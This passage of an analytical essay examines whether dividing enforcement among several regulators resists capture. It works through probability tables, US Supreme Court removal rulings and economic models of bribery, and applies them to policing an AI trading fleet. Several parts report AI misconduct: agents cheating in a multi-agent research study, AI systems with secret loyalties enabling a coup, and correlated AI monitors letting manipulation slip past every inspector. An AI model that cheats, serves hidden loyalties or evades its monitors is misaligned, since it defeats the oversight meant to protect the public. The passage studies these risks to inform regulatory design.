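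Clark notes that the objectors had no tools to stop the cheaters, and skybrian, in *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*, a forum post about the study, points out that nobody monitored the complaint box. Even a population with many agents willing to report misconduct may therefore need an outside body that reads their complaints and can act on them. That body must also be able to tell justified complaints from false ones, so recruiting agents as informers does not by itself solve the problem of human enforcers being outgrown.

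Even AI agents that are determined rivals might not protect people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments have served human interests largely because they needed human workers, consumers and citizens. As AI replaces people in these roles, the paper argues, competition will push decision-makers to rely on people less, and those who resist will lose out. No agent has to conspire for this to happen. Competition between AI branches could make it worse, because each branch would have a reason to drop any human reviewer who slowed it down.

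## Whether separate enforcers fail separately

If every branch of AI agents obeys the same person, three branches give no more protection than one. Human enforcers can have the same weakness without anybody intending it. If they owe their jobs to the same government, rely on the same firm's information or use the same AI model, whatever corrupts or misleads one of them will probably affect the others too.

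### What independence is worth

Let n be the number of enforcers and p the chance that the trading firm has captured any particular one. Assume for now that the captures are independent and that an enforcer the firm has not captured always detects and punishes a breach.

If any one of n enforcers can punish alone, the firm escapes only by capturing all of them. When each is captured independently with probability p, this happens with probability pⁿ. If all of them must agree to punish, capturing one is enough, and the firm escapes with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With three enforcers and p = 0.2, the firm escapes 0.8% of the time in the first case and 48.8% in the second. If any two of the three can punish together, the firm has to capture at least two, and the probability is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4%.

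Redundant enforcement looks far better, but it also puts innocent firms at greater risk. A competitor or a hostile politician could capture an enforcer and use it against a firm that has done nothing wrong, and one such capture is enough where any enforcer can punish alone. The table assumes that each enforcer also has a 20% chance of being captured in this way.

| Who can punish | A guilty firm escapes | An innocent firm is exposed to punishment |
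|---|---|---|
| A single enforcer | 20% | 20% |
| Any one of three | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| Any two of three | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Only all three together | 48.8% | 0.8% |

A majority of three is the only divided arrangement here that does better than a single enforcer at both punishing guilty firms and sparing innocent ones. Redundant enforcement makes most sense where a breach could be disastrous and a wrongful penalty is easy to reverse, as with a one-day suspension of trading. A right of appeal protects innocent firms, but it also gives a guilty firm another chance to escape punishment by capturing the court.

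### What a common cause does to the figures

Now suppose that one event can capture all three enforcers at once. It might be the election of a government that appoints all their heads and is friendly to the firm. Give this event a 5% chance, and let it form part of each enforcer's 20%, so that each one taken alone is exactly as reliable as before. If q is the chance that the firm captures an enforcer separately when the common event has not happened, then

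0.05 + 0.95q = 0.20,

which makes q about 0.158. The chance that the firm has captured all three is now

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158³ ≈ 5.4%,

almost seven times the earlier figure. Nobody could discover this by inspecting the enforcers one at a time, because the danger lies in what they share.

| Number of enforcers, any of which can punish alone | Guilty firm escapes, independent captures | Guilty firm escapes, 5% common cause |
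|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 5.06% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 5.00% |

Extra enforcers can never push the risk below 5%, and after the third they hardly reduce it at all. Halving the risk from the common cause to 2.5%, while keeping each enforcer's total risk at 20%, would lower the risk with three enforcers to about 3.1%. Someone who wants to strengthen a divided system should therefore find out what the existing enforcers have in common before adding another.

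### One president over many agencies

The power to dismiss the heads of agencies can be a common cause of this kind. For most of the twentieth century, American law tried to limit this power. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices, had five members who served seven-year terms. No more than three could belong to one party, and the president could dismiss a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court unanimously upheld this limit in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), and Congress later created dozens of agencies with similar protections.

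In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing them of any of these faults. Slaughter sued. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the president in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution grants "the executive Power" to one president, that officials who use that power do so on the president's behalf, and that the president must therefore be free to remove them at will. *Humphrey's Executor* had avoided this conclusion by treating the FTC's work as partly legislative and partly judicial, with none of it executive. Roberts answered that the commission is executing the law when, under some 80 statutes, it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies in its own proceedings and sues in federal court.

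The decision directly concerned only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove the members of dozens of similar commissions at will. If so, the president could replace the heads of a competition agency, a consumer agency and a financial regulator, even if each agency had its own staff and could act against the trading firm separately.

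Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the ruling but warned about this effect. Congress had given the agencies wide powers to make rules and judge cases, possibly because it believed that no president would control them. Gorsuch described a business out of favor with the White House that might survive one agency's investigation, then face a hostile new rule from a second, a hearing before a third and prosecution for a crime that a fourth has just defined. A president who directs several agencies can use any one of them to punish an enemy, and can protect a friend by restraining them all.

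Roberts replied to such worries that "the diffusion of power carries with it a diffusion of accountability." If the president is responsible for every agency, voters know whom to blame and remove. He cited *Federalist 70*, where Hamilton also objected that shared power obscures blame. Roberts denied that independent agencies had ever been free of politics, and argued that protecting them from the president tended to make them more dependent on Congress.

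The history of *Humphrey's Executor* supports him on that last point. As Gorsuch tells it, William Humphrey joined the FTC in the 1920s mainly because he was loyal to the Republican party, and he had close ties to lumber companies that an FTC investigation had given bad publicity. The limit on dismissal protected the commission from the president but not from other possible captors, and it shielded an official who may have been close to the industry he policed.

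Still, accountability through the president offers a way to repair the agencies after they have failed together, but doesn't make them fail separately. The repair is slow because presidential elections come every four years. Voters may also overlook the failure, as they overlooked the oil quotas Stigler described, and a president in a second term can't run again.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent, which two other justices joined, objected that the Constitution does not mention removal and that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had relied on the old rule. She also showed that other safeguards depend on protection from dismissal. If the president can dismiss members at any time, a seven-year term means little, and so does a limit on how many members can come from one party, because he can dismiss the rest. When the Court ruled, the FTC had two members left. Sotomayor admitted that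 neither she nor the majority knew whether the change would bring oppression or better accountability, which she thought was a reason to leave the choice to elected politicians.

Congress could respond, but most of its options protect against only one of the two dangers. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present for an agency to act, or requiring so many votes that at least one member of the minority party must agree. The Senate could also refuse to confirm the president's nominees. These forms of joint consent to agency action would make it harder for a president to persecute a company, but they can't make an agency punish a company that the president favors. A president who wanted no enforcement could dismiss enough members to leave the agency unable to act. Congress could instead take back the agencies' powers, but Gorsuch pointed out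 that a president would probably veto this, so it would need a two-thirds majority in each house.

### Why the Federal Reserve is different

On the same day, the Court protected the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, from the rule it had just announced. In August 2025 Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, over an allegation of mortgage fraud. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court allowed her to stay in office while she challenged the dismissal. Roberts, again writing for the majority, held that the president could remove a governor only for a substantial cause, and only after telling her of the evidence and letting her respond. The Court did not decide whether the allegation was true or would justify dismissal.

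Roberts explained that if any alleged misstep could serve as a pretext for removal, a Federal Reserve governor would keep that threat in mind when deciding what to say and how to vote. The same reasoning seems to apply to an FTC commissioner. Roberts distinguished the Federal Reserve on historical grounds, because the early United States had chartered two national banks that were largely free of presidential control. Hamilton had insisted on private directors for the first bank because he feared that even a suspicion of political manipulation would ruin its credit, though he wanted a single executive to answer for everything else.

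The vote was 5–4. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Federal Reserve as the only exception so far. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, saw a "serious tension" with the FTC ruling. Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook* calls the historical account superficial and notes that the early banks were mostly privately owned and not central banks in the modern sense. If courts require a historical precedent of this kind before they allow independence, a new AI regulator will struggle to find one.

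The limit on dismissal is one of several obstacles to a president who wants to control the Federal Reserve. Governors also serve staggered 14-year terms, Congress does not control the Fed's budget, and representatives of twelve regional banks share in setting policy. Good Authority's *SCOTUS stays Cook slaughter* warns that presidents have other ways to apply pressure, and that the Court left open whether a president can dismiss the heads of the regional banks. Commercial banks own those regional banks, so this arrangement helps protect the Fed from the president but also gives the industry a way to influence it.

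The *Slaughter* ruling does not apply to courts, state governments or foreign regulators. A foreign regulator may therefore add more protection than a fourth federal agency would in policing the trading fleet. Shared party loyalty can still make Congress and states run by the president's party less independent of the president.

### When nobody has to agree to carry out the order

A president who controls the head of every agency still needs people to carry out orders. An investigator told to drop the case against the trading firm can refuse, resign, or tell a court or a newspaper. The law is unsettled on how far down the ranks the president's power to dismiss extends. The ABA Journal reports that Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, found the ruling's language so broad that it might give the president direct control over nearly all federal employees, although other precedents protect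 them. Gorsuch noted that a 2026 regulation had already made it easier to dismiss people in tens of thousands more positions.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this obstacle. Anyone trying to seize power illegally has always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers and officials. If AI systems can do these people's work, a leader can replace them with systems loyal only to that leader. The authors warn that a very small group, or even one person, could then stage a coup in an established democracy.

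Each person whose help a leader needs holds a small, informal veto. If an illegal order needs the help of 20 officials, and each independently obeys with a probability of 95%, all 20 obey only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If it needs 100 officials, they all obey less than 1% of the time. But if copies of one AI system replace the officials, and the system obeys such orders 95% of the time with every copy making the same choice, the order succeeds 95% of the time, however many jobs are involved.

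Officials do not decide independently, since they share fears and loyalties, and a leader can often replace one who refuses. Copies of one AI model also do not always act alike. In Google DeepMind's experiment with 100 agents, some copies cheated while others reported them. Still, comparing officials with AI copies shows why involving many people gives the public some protection, and why using many copies may not.

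AI staff could also be a better check than human staff. Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, suggested on a Future of Life Institute podcast that organizations should use AI systems that follow the law and report suspicious activity to several powerful people, instead of systems that obey whoever is in charge. An AI inspector like this would have no career or pension to lose. If it worked, every office might refuse an illegal order from a president.

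If every inspector were the same AI, its training and instructions would be a common cause of failure. Anyone who could change them could capture every inspector at once. Davidson and colleagues also warn that an AI system might have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, so a government could unknowingly staff its agencies with AI that serves someone else. One remedy they propose is buying AI for critical systems from several independent providers. This would help only if models from different companies failed in different ways.

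### Different models, same mistakes

The best measurements so far come from tests of knowledge and judgment, and they are discouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choice would have produced a match a third of the time. On a second set, the models matched 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

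Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Kim and colleagues also tested how such similarity affects a group of decision-makers. They had models rank real resumes for jobs, with each simulated employer interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants independently, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews (0.75²⁰). When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some employers may have drawn the same model, which would explain part of the gap. An applicant whom one model underrates has little to gain from applying elsewhere.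 Likewise, a manipulator who deceives one regulator's model has a good chance of deceiving the next.

Two studies from 2026 translate this into numbers of independent votes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, examined ten AI models acting as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 would mean identical errors. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would supply the same information:

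n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation).

For ten judges this is 10 ÷ 2.89, or about 3.5, which matches their result. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. Hossain and colleagues found even more dependence among the most accurate judges, including judges from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated that its nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes and found almost no benefit from adding judges after the fifth.

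A correlation of 0.21 can greatly raise the risk of joint failure. Any two enforcers in the example above are correlated to this degree, and their 5% common cause raised the risk that all three fail from 0.8% to 5.4%. If three regulators used AI inspectors that each missed 20% of manipulations and were as correlated as these judges, about one manipulation in twenty might get past all three. The exact figure would depend on whether most of the models share a blind spot or only a few do.

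The way enforcers combine their findings also matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that when models answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. If any one AI inspector can raise an alarm, the group may still catch a violation that most of its members miss, but it will also raise more false alarms.

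Every model got the remaining 1.6% of questions wrong, which shows how a common cause of error limits the benefit of using several models. Fifteen models that were each wrong half the time, independently of one another, would all miss only about one question in 33,000.

These studies undermine the assumption that a regulator who buys models from three companies gets three independent judgments. But all of them measure honest mistakes, so they don't show that different models would be equally easy to bribe, persuade or turn against the public. They also don't show that AI inspectors are more alike than human inspectors, who often share an education, a profession and a source of information.

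Using AI to check AI is also risky. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistake. In some cases, it overrates models from its own company the most. An inspector who reads the fleet's records with a model from the company that built the fleet may therefore miss the errors the fleet makes.

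The most promising remedies use evidence from outside the models. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing the judges on a small set of cases with known answers to find their shared mistakes before relying on their agreement. *JuryProbe* (2026) identifies approvals where the judges are likely to be wrong together and sends them to be checked against outside evidence. For the trading fleet, regulators could plant known manipulations in the records and see which ones all their models miss. They could also compare the firm's records with the exchange's, which the firm did not write.

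## Whether division makes capture dearer or cheaper

The figures for how often a guilty firm escapes assumed a fixed chance of capturing each enforcer. Dividing authority can change that chance, because it changes what an enforcer has to sell and how tempting the money is. Three economic models give three different answers about whether the chance rises or falls.

Laffont (2000), in *Multiregulation and Development*, asks why a government would want more than one regulator at all. If regulators cared only about the public, and the government could write a contract for every eventuality, a single centre could collect everybody's information and do whatever several regulators could. Laffont and Tirole (1989), in *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, similarly argue that legal limits on a regulator's powers generally do only harm if the regulator is sure to serve the public. Most of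 the economic case for dividing authority as a defense against capture therefore rests on doubt that regulators will serve the public.

### Regulators who sell their silence

*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) models a regulated firm that can bribe a regulator to keep any secret the regulator discovers. The paper shows that splitting tasks and sources of information among several self-interested regulators can make capture harder by leaving each with less discretion to abuse.

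*Separation of powers and development* (Laffont and Meleu, 2001) uses a simpler model of the same idea, which Laffont sets out in an appendix. A firm produces something for the government at a cost per unit that is either low or high, and only the firm knows which. A low-cost firm that passes for a high-cost one collects the cost difference, Δθ, on each of the q units that the government orders from high-cost firms, so its secret is worth Δθ × q.

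The government sends a regulator, who sometimes finds proof that the cost is low. The regulator can hide this proof but cannot forge it. Bribes are awkward to pass on and to spend, so a dollar of bribe is worth only k dollars to the regulator, where k lies between 0 and 1. To make honesty at least as attractive as silence, the government must pay a reward s for each proof, such that

s ≥ k × Δθ × q.

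To prevent collusion, the regulator's reward must be at least as large as the value to the regulator of the largest bribe the firm could offer. Economists call this a collusion-proofness constraint. If k is the fraction of a bribe's value that reaches the regulator, the regulator needs no reward when k is 0 and a reward equal to the firm's largest possible bribe when k is 1.

Now let two regulators look for proof through different sources. The first one to find some doesn't know whether the second has found it too. If the second reports, the secret is out and the firm will pay nothing for the first one's silence. A bribe is worth having only when the second regulator has found nothing, so the constraint becomes

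expected reward for reporting ≥ m × k × Δθ × q,

where m is the chance that the other regulator has come up empty. Each regulator's honesty spoils the other's market, and neither takes this into account.

Invented figures for the trading fleet illustrate the saving. Escaping punishment is worth 10 million dollars to the firm, and k is 0.5, so no inspector values a bribe at more than 5 million. Each of two sources independently reveals manipulation in 60% of guilty cases. A single inspector with both sources finds proof 84% of the time and needs a 5 million reward each time to refuse a bribe, which averages 4.2 million per guilty firm. Two separate inspectors each find proof 60% of the time and need an expected reward of only 2 million each time (5 million × the 0.4 chance that the other finds nothing), which averages 2.4 million per guilty firm for the two together.

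| Who holds the two sources | Average rewards needed per guilty firm |
|---|---|
| One inspector | 4.2 million |
| Two inspectors who decide separately | 2.4 million |
| Two inspectors who compare findings before dealing with the firm | 4.2 million |
| Two inspectors who always find the same proof, but decide separately | 0 |

The government could pay an inspector 5 million, or slightly more, for reporting alone, and pay neither inspector if both report. This would also address the risk that both inspectors habitually stay silent, since either would then gain by reporting.

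In the third row, each inspector learns what the other has found before approaching the firm. They can then coordinate their demands, and the whole saving disappears. Laffont and Meleu therefore assume each regulator must decide whether to take a bribe before knowing what the other knows.

The last row shows that overlap in what the inspectors find is an advantage in this model, despite the evidence that shared blind spots weaken a group of enforcers. Enforcers should ideally see the same evidence but have different loyalties. For a given chance that at least one inspector finds proof, separating them helps more as their findings become more alike, because an inspector who is sure that a colleague has the same proof has nothing to sell. A Valencian ditch-rider was in much the same position when the next farmer in line had also seen the theft.

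The 1999 article relies on a different obstacle to bribery. Each regulator sees a different part of the firm's business, and as Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010) explain in *The Public Management of Risk*, separating regulators leaves each of them bargaining without full information. A regulator who asks for too large a bribe risks refusal, because the firm may have less to hide than the regulator expected. Laffont and Martimort assume that regulators make only "safe" demands, which the firm would accept whatever its hidden characteristics. Their result still holds if the firm's preferences or the order of moves change, but only under that assumption.

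Such arguments assume that the regulators won't collude with each other, which Laffont considers a major weakness. If they collude perfectly, they amount to a single regulator. Having them supervise each other can even help them collude, since each can then return the other's favors. A government can make collusion harder by controlling which information each regulator receives. But Laffont and Meleu find that the countries with the most to gain from separation, because bribery is easy there, also have the most trouble keeping regulators apart.

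### What separation costs

Dividing regulation to save on rewards can also reduce efficiency. *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999) models two regulators that set terms for the same firm, one after the other. Compared with a single regulator, they leave the firm with less profit from its private information, but they also make the industry less efficient. Something similar could happen to the trading firm if the licensing office and the foreign regulator each limit its activity without regard to the other's limits. Even if each limit were sensible on its own, the two together might stop useful trades.

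Martimort also found that this drawback can become a benefit over time. A regulator often makes a commitment that both sides later want to abandon. For example, an inspector may threaten to suspend the fleet for six months if the firm fails an audit. After a failure, a long suspension would hurt investors as well as the firm, and the inspector and the firm may both prefer a quiet compromise. If the firm expects this, the threat won't make it careful. Separate regulators find it harder to renegotiate, so their commitments are more believable.

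Whether separating regulators does more good than harm may depend on how much money is involved. Hemsley (2016), in *Corruption and optimal regulation under common agency*, finds that separating corruptible regulators is worthwhile when the regulated project is large. A large project gives the regulators more to take, and separation stops them from coordinating to take all of it. On a small project, the distortions from having two regulators can do more harm than the corruption that separation prevents.

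A single agency can also be easier to influence. In *Transaction Costs, Institutional Design and the Separation of Powers* (Laffont and Martimort, 1998), several interest groups try to sway the government, and dealing with one agency helps them coordinate. This counts against Sunstein's AI commission whether or not its commissioners are honest, since chip makers, AI companies and their investors would all have the same five people to lobby.

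### Officials who sell permissions

The economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny took a much less favorable view of division in *Corruption* (1993). In their model, officials sell permissions, such as licences, and choose their bribes independently. Hiriart and colleagues summarize the result as excessive bribery caused by having several officials.

Suppose, for example, that the values applicants place on a permission are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the total bribe is P, a share 1 − P of them will pay it. A single official who charges p earns p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2, when half the applicants buy.

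If an applicant needs the consent of two officials, who charge p₁ and p₂, the first earns p₁(1 − p₁ − p₂) and does best by charging (1 − p₂)/2. Likewise, the second does best by charging (1 − p₁)/2, and both conditions hold only when each charges 1/3. The total bribe rises to 2/3, and only a third of the applicants pay it. Each official ignores the applicants that the other loses when the bribe goes up.

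If either official can grant the permission alone, they compete. Each can win all the applicants by charging slightly less than the other, so the price falls to zero.

| Whose consent an applicant needs | Bribe to each official | Total price | Share of applicants who buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One official | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both of two officials | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| All of five officials | 1/6 | 5/6 | 1/6 |
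| Either of two officials | 0 | 0 | All |

When applicants deserve a permission, such as a licence to sell medicine that meets the safety standard, joint consent is the worst arrangement in the table and competition is the best. Requiring fewer signatures or letting applicants choose between offices should reduce petty corruption in such licensing.

### When officials sell impunity

The lesson reverses when enforcers sell impunity, meaning the freedom to break a rule without punishment. This is an inference from the example, using the same arithmetic. If the applicants are firms that would gain from manipulating the market, and each of two enforcers can punish alone, a firm has to bribe both. The price of impunity rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and a third of the firms break the rule instead of half, so the need for both enforcers' consent now protects the public.

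Competition between enforcers makes capture cheaper. If either of two enforcers can excuse a breach on behalf of both, for instance because a settlement with one bars the other from acting, they will undercut each other until impunity costs nothing. Every firm that wants to manipulate the market can then do so.

According to the appendix in Laffont's paper, the economists Susan Rose-Ackerman and Roger Congleton had already argued that it may be best to increase the number of people someone must bribe to get a permit. That advice makes sense for permits the applicant should not have, but it would be bad advice for an office that issues birth certificates.

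Even for impunity, a higher price deters only firms that value the breach at less than the price. With n enforcers, the total price is n/(n + 1). A firm that values manipulation at 0.9 will therefore pay the 2/3 that two enforcers charge, or the 5/6 that five charge, and it would take ten to deter it. Dividing enforcement in this way is least effective against the firms with the most to gain.

The enforcers also have a reason to cooperate. Two who charge 1/3 each earn 2/9 between them, but they would earn 1/4 if they agreed on a joint price of 1/2. Such an agreement also helps applicants when the enforcers sell permissions that people deserve, but when they sell impunity, it makes capture cheaper for the firm and increases the number of breaches. As in Laffont's argument, the protection depends on the enforcers not cooperating.

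This removes much of the apparent conflict between the first two models. In both, officials who act separately reduce one another's gains from corruption. The public benefits when the corruption involves hiding misconduct and suffers when it involves charging people for what they are entitled to.

The remaining disagreement is about what the government does about corruption. Shleifer and Vishny treat the value of what officials sell as fixed, and Hiriart and colleagues object that this ignores how the government might respond. Laffont likewise thinks it is misleading to conclude that centralized regulation is less corrupt without considering that a government can reward regulators for honesty and exploit their lack of coordination. This criticism is fair where a government is able and willing to respond, but Shleifer and Vishny's simpler model may be closer to the truth where the government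 does nothing or shares in the bribes.

### Officials with less to lose

The third model concerns how checks affect the officials themselves. *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik, 2011) tries to explain why majorities in Latin America had voted to give presidents more power. It argues that checks and balances reduce what politicians take for themselves, which should make voters want to keep them, but that politicians who take less are also "cheaper to buy".

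The basic model, which changed little in the 2013 version, has a poor majority and a rich minority. Events take place in this order:

1. Voters decide in a referendum whether to have checks and balances.
2. They elect a president and a legislator, and the poor majority chooses people from its own group.
3. Everyone learns whether the rich have managed to organize, which happens with probability q.
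4. If they have, they can offer bribes.
5. The president sets taxes, payments to rich and poor, and the rents that politicians keep. With checks, the legislator can change who gets the rents but nothing else.

The president cares about both money and the poor, and values the first dollars of private gain most. With checks, the legislator would take all the rents, so the president sets them at zero, for the same reason as in Forteza and Pereyra's model. The outcome differs when the rich offer a bribe, because a president with no rents strongly wants money.

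A numerical case makes this concrete. Let taxes bring in 40, and let the president's satisfaction be

4√M + T,

where M is the president's private gain from rents and bribes, and T is what the poor receive.

Without checks, the president does best by keeping 4 and giving the poor 36, for a satisfaction of 4√4 + 36 = 44. With checks and no bribe, the president keeps nothing and the poor get all 40. Suppose the rich ask the president to move 8 from the poor to them. A president who has nothing will agree for a bribe of 4, because 4√4 = 8 makes up for the poor's loss. A president who already has 4 would want another 12, because it takes a total of 16 to raise 4√M from 8 to 16. The rich gain only 8 from the transfer, so they would pay a bribe of 4 but not one of 12.

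| Constitution | What the poor receive | Price of moving 8 from poor to rich |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 36 | 12, so the rich do not pay |
| Checks, rich not organized | 40 | No offer |
| Checks, rich organized | 32 | 4 |

With checks, the poor can expect 40 − 8q. If q is above one half, this is less than 36, and they are better off without checks. They then accept a president who takes 4 for certain, because this president is too expensive for the rich to buy.

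The threshold depends on how much the president cares about money. If the 4 in the formula were 10, the president would keep 25 without checks and leave the poor 15. With checks, a bribe of 16 would be enough to take all 40 from the poor. The poor would vote to remove the checks only if q were above 62.5%. In general, when a bribe leaves the poor with nothing, the threshold equals the president's unchecked rents divided by total revenue.

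The rich can therefore end up worse off by being better organized. In the first case, checks give them an expected gain of 4q, which rises to 2 as q approaches one half. If q exceeds one half, voters remove the checks and the rich gain nothing.

### The referendums, and what limits the result

Acemoglu and colleagues cite three referendums. In December 1999, 72% of those who voted in Venezuela approved a constitution that abolished one house of the legislature and moved legislative powers to President Hugo Chávez. In September 2008, 64% of Ecuadorian voters approved a constitution that let President Rafael Correa suspend the legislature and run for two more terms. In January 2009, 61% of Bolivian voters chose to give President Evo Morales more power and remove the one-term limit.

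The histories fit the model in some ways. In Ecuador, Abdalá Bucaram won the presidency in 1996 by promising redistribution, dropped the promise in office and lost power to street protests within a year. Other presidents followed the same path, so voters had reason to fear that the next one would also change sides. Correa told the congress in 2007 that his government was not for sale. In Bolivia, the share of people satisfied with democracy rose from 24% in 2005 to 50% in 2009, while checks on the president weakened.

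This evidence suggests the mechanism but doesn't establish it. A president who only wanted more power would also accuse the old elite of buying politicians. The paper acknowledges that none of the three presidents argued that checks make a president cheaper to buy, and that its evidence doesn't show exactly why voters supported the changes. Political scientists have offered other explanations for Chávez's success, including economic decline and high oil prices.

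Acemoglu and colleagues limit their claim to "weakly-institutionalized" countries, where an organized elite can often influence policy through bribery, lobbying or other non-electoral means. If the elite has no chance of doing so (q = 0), voters in the model always keep the checks. The result also requires politicians with mixed motives. The poor would never want to remove checks if politicians cared only about money, and checks would make no difference if politicians didn't care about money at all.

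If honest judges stop a share s of the bribery, the chance that bribery succeeds falls from q to (1 − s)q. In the first numerical case, voters would remove the checks if q were 80%, but they would keep the checks if a court stopped half the bribes and so lowered that chance to 40%.

Even a corruptible judge can help. Suppose the judge always learns of bribery and has the same preferences as the president, so the rich have to pay both. Their best offer then takes only 4 from the poor and pays each official 1. The poor receive 36 when the rich organize and 40 when they don't, so they no longer gain by removing the checks, however large q is. As in the example of impunity, having to bribe one more person reduces the damage.

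The paper's other variations mostly preserve its main result. Checks can still backfire if the legislature can veto every part of the policy, or if, as in *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability*, one body sets taxes and another decides spending. With a different formula for politicians' preferences, greater inequality makes voters more likely to remove checks. Giving the rich seats in the legislature can also backfire, because the majority may respond by taking away the legislature's power.

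The basic model leaves out a simple remedy, paying the official openly. If the president in the first numerical case receives a salary of 1 that the legislature can't touch, the best offer the rich can make is a bribe of 3 to move 4 from the poor. When q is 60%, the poor can then expect 36.6, compared with 36 without checks and 35.2 with checks but no salary. Checks make an official cheap to bribe when they take away illicit gains without replacing them. The rewards in Laffont and Meleu's model prevent this, which is one reason it reaches a more favorable conclusion about division.

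### Which results carry over to enforcers of AI rules

Laffont and Martimort's argument would apply best if two teams could each discover the same breach. For example, two groups of evaluators might test one AI model for a forbidden capability. Each group would need to decide what to report before learning the other's results. Evaluators have good reasons to share what they know, but they could send sealed reports to a third body before comparing notes. If both teams depend on the company for access, it may be able to hide the breach from both, and rewards for reporting would then not help because neither team would have found any evidence.

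Rewards are a harder problem. If hiding a breach is worth $1 billion to an AI company and k is 0.5, a single evaluator would need a reward of $500 million to be sure of staying honest. With a second team that misses the breach 40% of the time, the expected reward falls to $200 million, and with one that misses it 1% of the time, to $5 million. No public agency pays its own staff anything close to $500 million or even $200 million. To keep them honest, it would have to rely on a high chance that others will find the breach, or on making bribes less useful. A ban on later jobs in the industry would help make bribes less useful, because a well-paid job is legal and easy to enjoy, which puts k close to 1.

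Shleifer and Vishny's model gives a reason not to require many signatures for ordinary AI products. Each office could demand a favor, and a small company with a useful medical tool might give up while a large one complied. More signatures make more sense for a system that could do great harm, where wrongly granting permission is close to granting impunity. After a breach, each enforcer should be able to punish without the others, and a settlement with one should not bind the rest.

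The third result matters most where an AI company can offer officials much more than their posts do and courts are unlikely to intervene. It also applies to some extent in countries with strong courts, since campaign support and job offers are often legal. A reform meant to prevent abuse by cutting an inspector's pay, standing and discretion could make the company's offer more attractive.

Assigning inspection before an accident and investigation afterwards to different people does fairly well by all these standards. Hiriart and colleagues model a firm that can skimp on safety and bribe whoever finds out. They assume that large bribes are proportionally harder to hide and enjoy than small ones. A monitor who does both jobs can collect a moderate bribe whether or not an accident happens. If a separate investigator might trace the money after an accident, the firm can safely pay the first monitor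 only when no investigation follows. It then has to pay a larger bribe less often, and a larger share of the money is wasted.

For example, let a bribe of b million be worth b − b²/20 million to the monitor. A bribe of 4 million, paid whatever happens, is worth 3.2 million. A bribe of 8 million that the firm can pay only half the time costs the firm the same on average, but its average worth to the monitor is only 2.4 million. Hiriart and colleagues find that separation prevents capture at lower cost and makes both kinds of inspection worth using more often. They too assume that the two monitors don't collude.

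Canada's Department of Transport set aviation safety standards, licensed airlines, ran airports and investigated crashes until worries about its independence led the government to create a separate safety board. The US Department of Energy did the opposite when it merged the office that guided nuclear sites on safety with the one that oversaw them, which Hiriart and colleagues think may have been unwise. For AI, the same reasoning favors having different people test models before release and investigate incidents. But the investigator deters bribery only if accidents are small enough to learn from, and a company may not fear an inquiry into a disaster that would ruin it anyway.

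## What happens when the regulated choose their enforcer

Many firms can choose their enforcer, although the models of bribery assume that a firm must deal with whichever enforcers have authority over it. Companies hire their own auditors, banks choose which agency licenses them, and car owners pick the garage that tests their exhaust. In enforcer shopping, a regulated party picks whichever of several enforcers suits it. This resembles residents' ability to move away, which can keep local governments responsive, but here the people who can leave are those the rule restrains rather than those it protects.

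A firm that can shop around for its enforcer can get past even honest ones. Suppose that the trading firm wants a licence for a dangerous fleet, and that each licensing office would mistakenly grant one 30% of the time, independently of the others. Whether extra offices help the firm or the public depends on who chooses between them.

| Number of offices | Firm tries each in turn until one agrees | Government picks one at random | Every office must agree |
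|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 30% | 9% |
| 3 | 66% | 30% | 3% |
| 6 | 88% | 30% | 0.07% |

These figures are based on the assumption that the offices keep their standards when they compete. Competing offices that earn money from applicants have a reason to lower their standards.

### Garages that compete for customers

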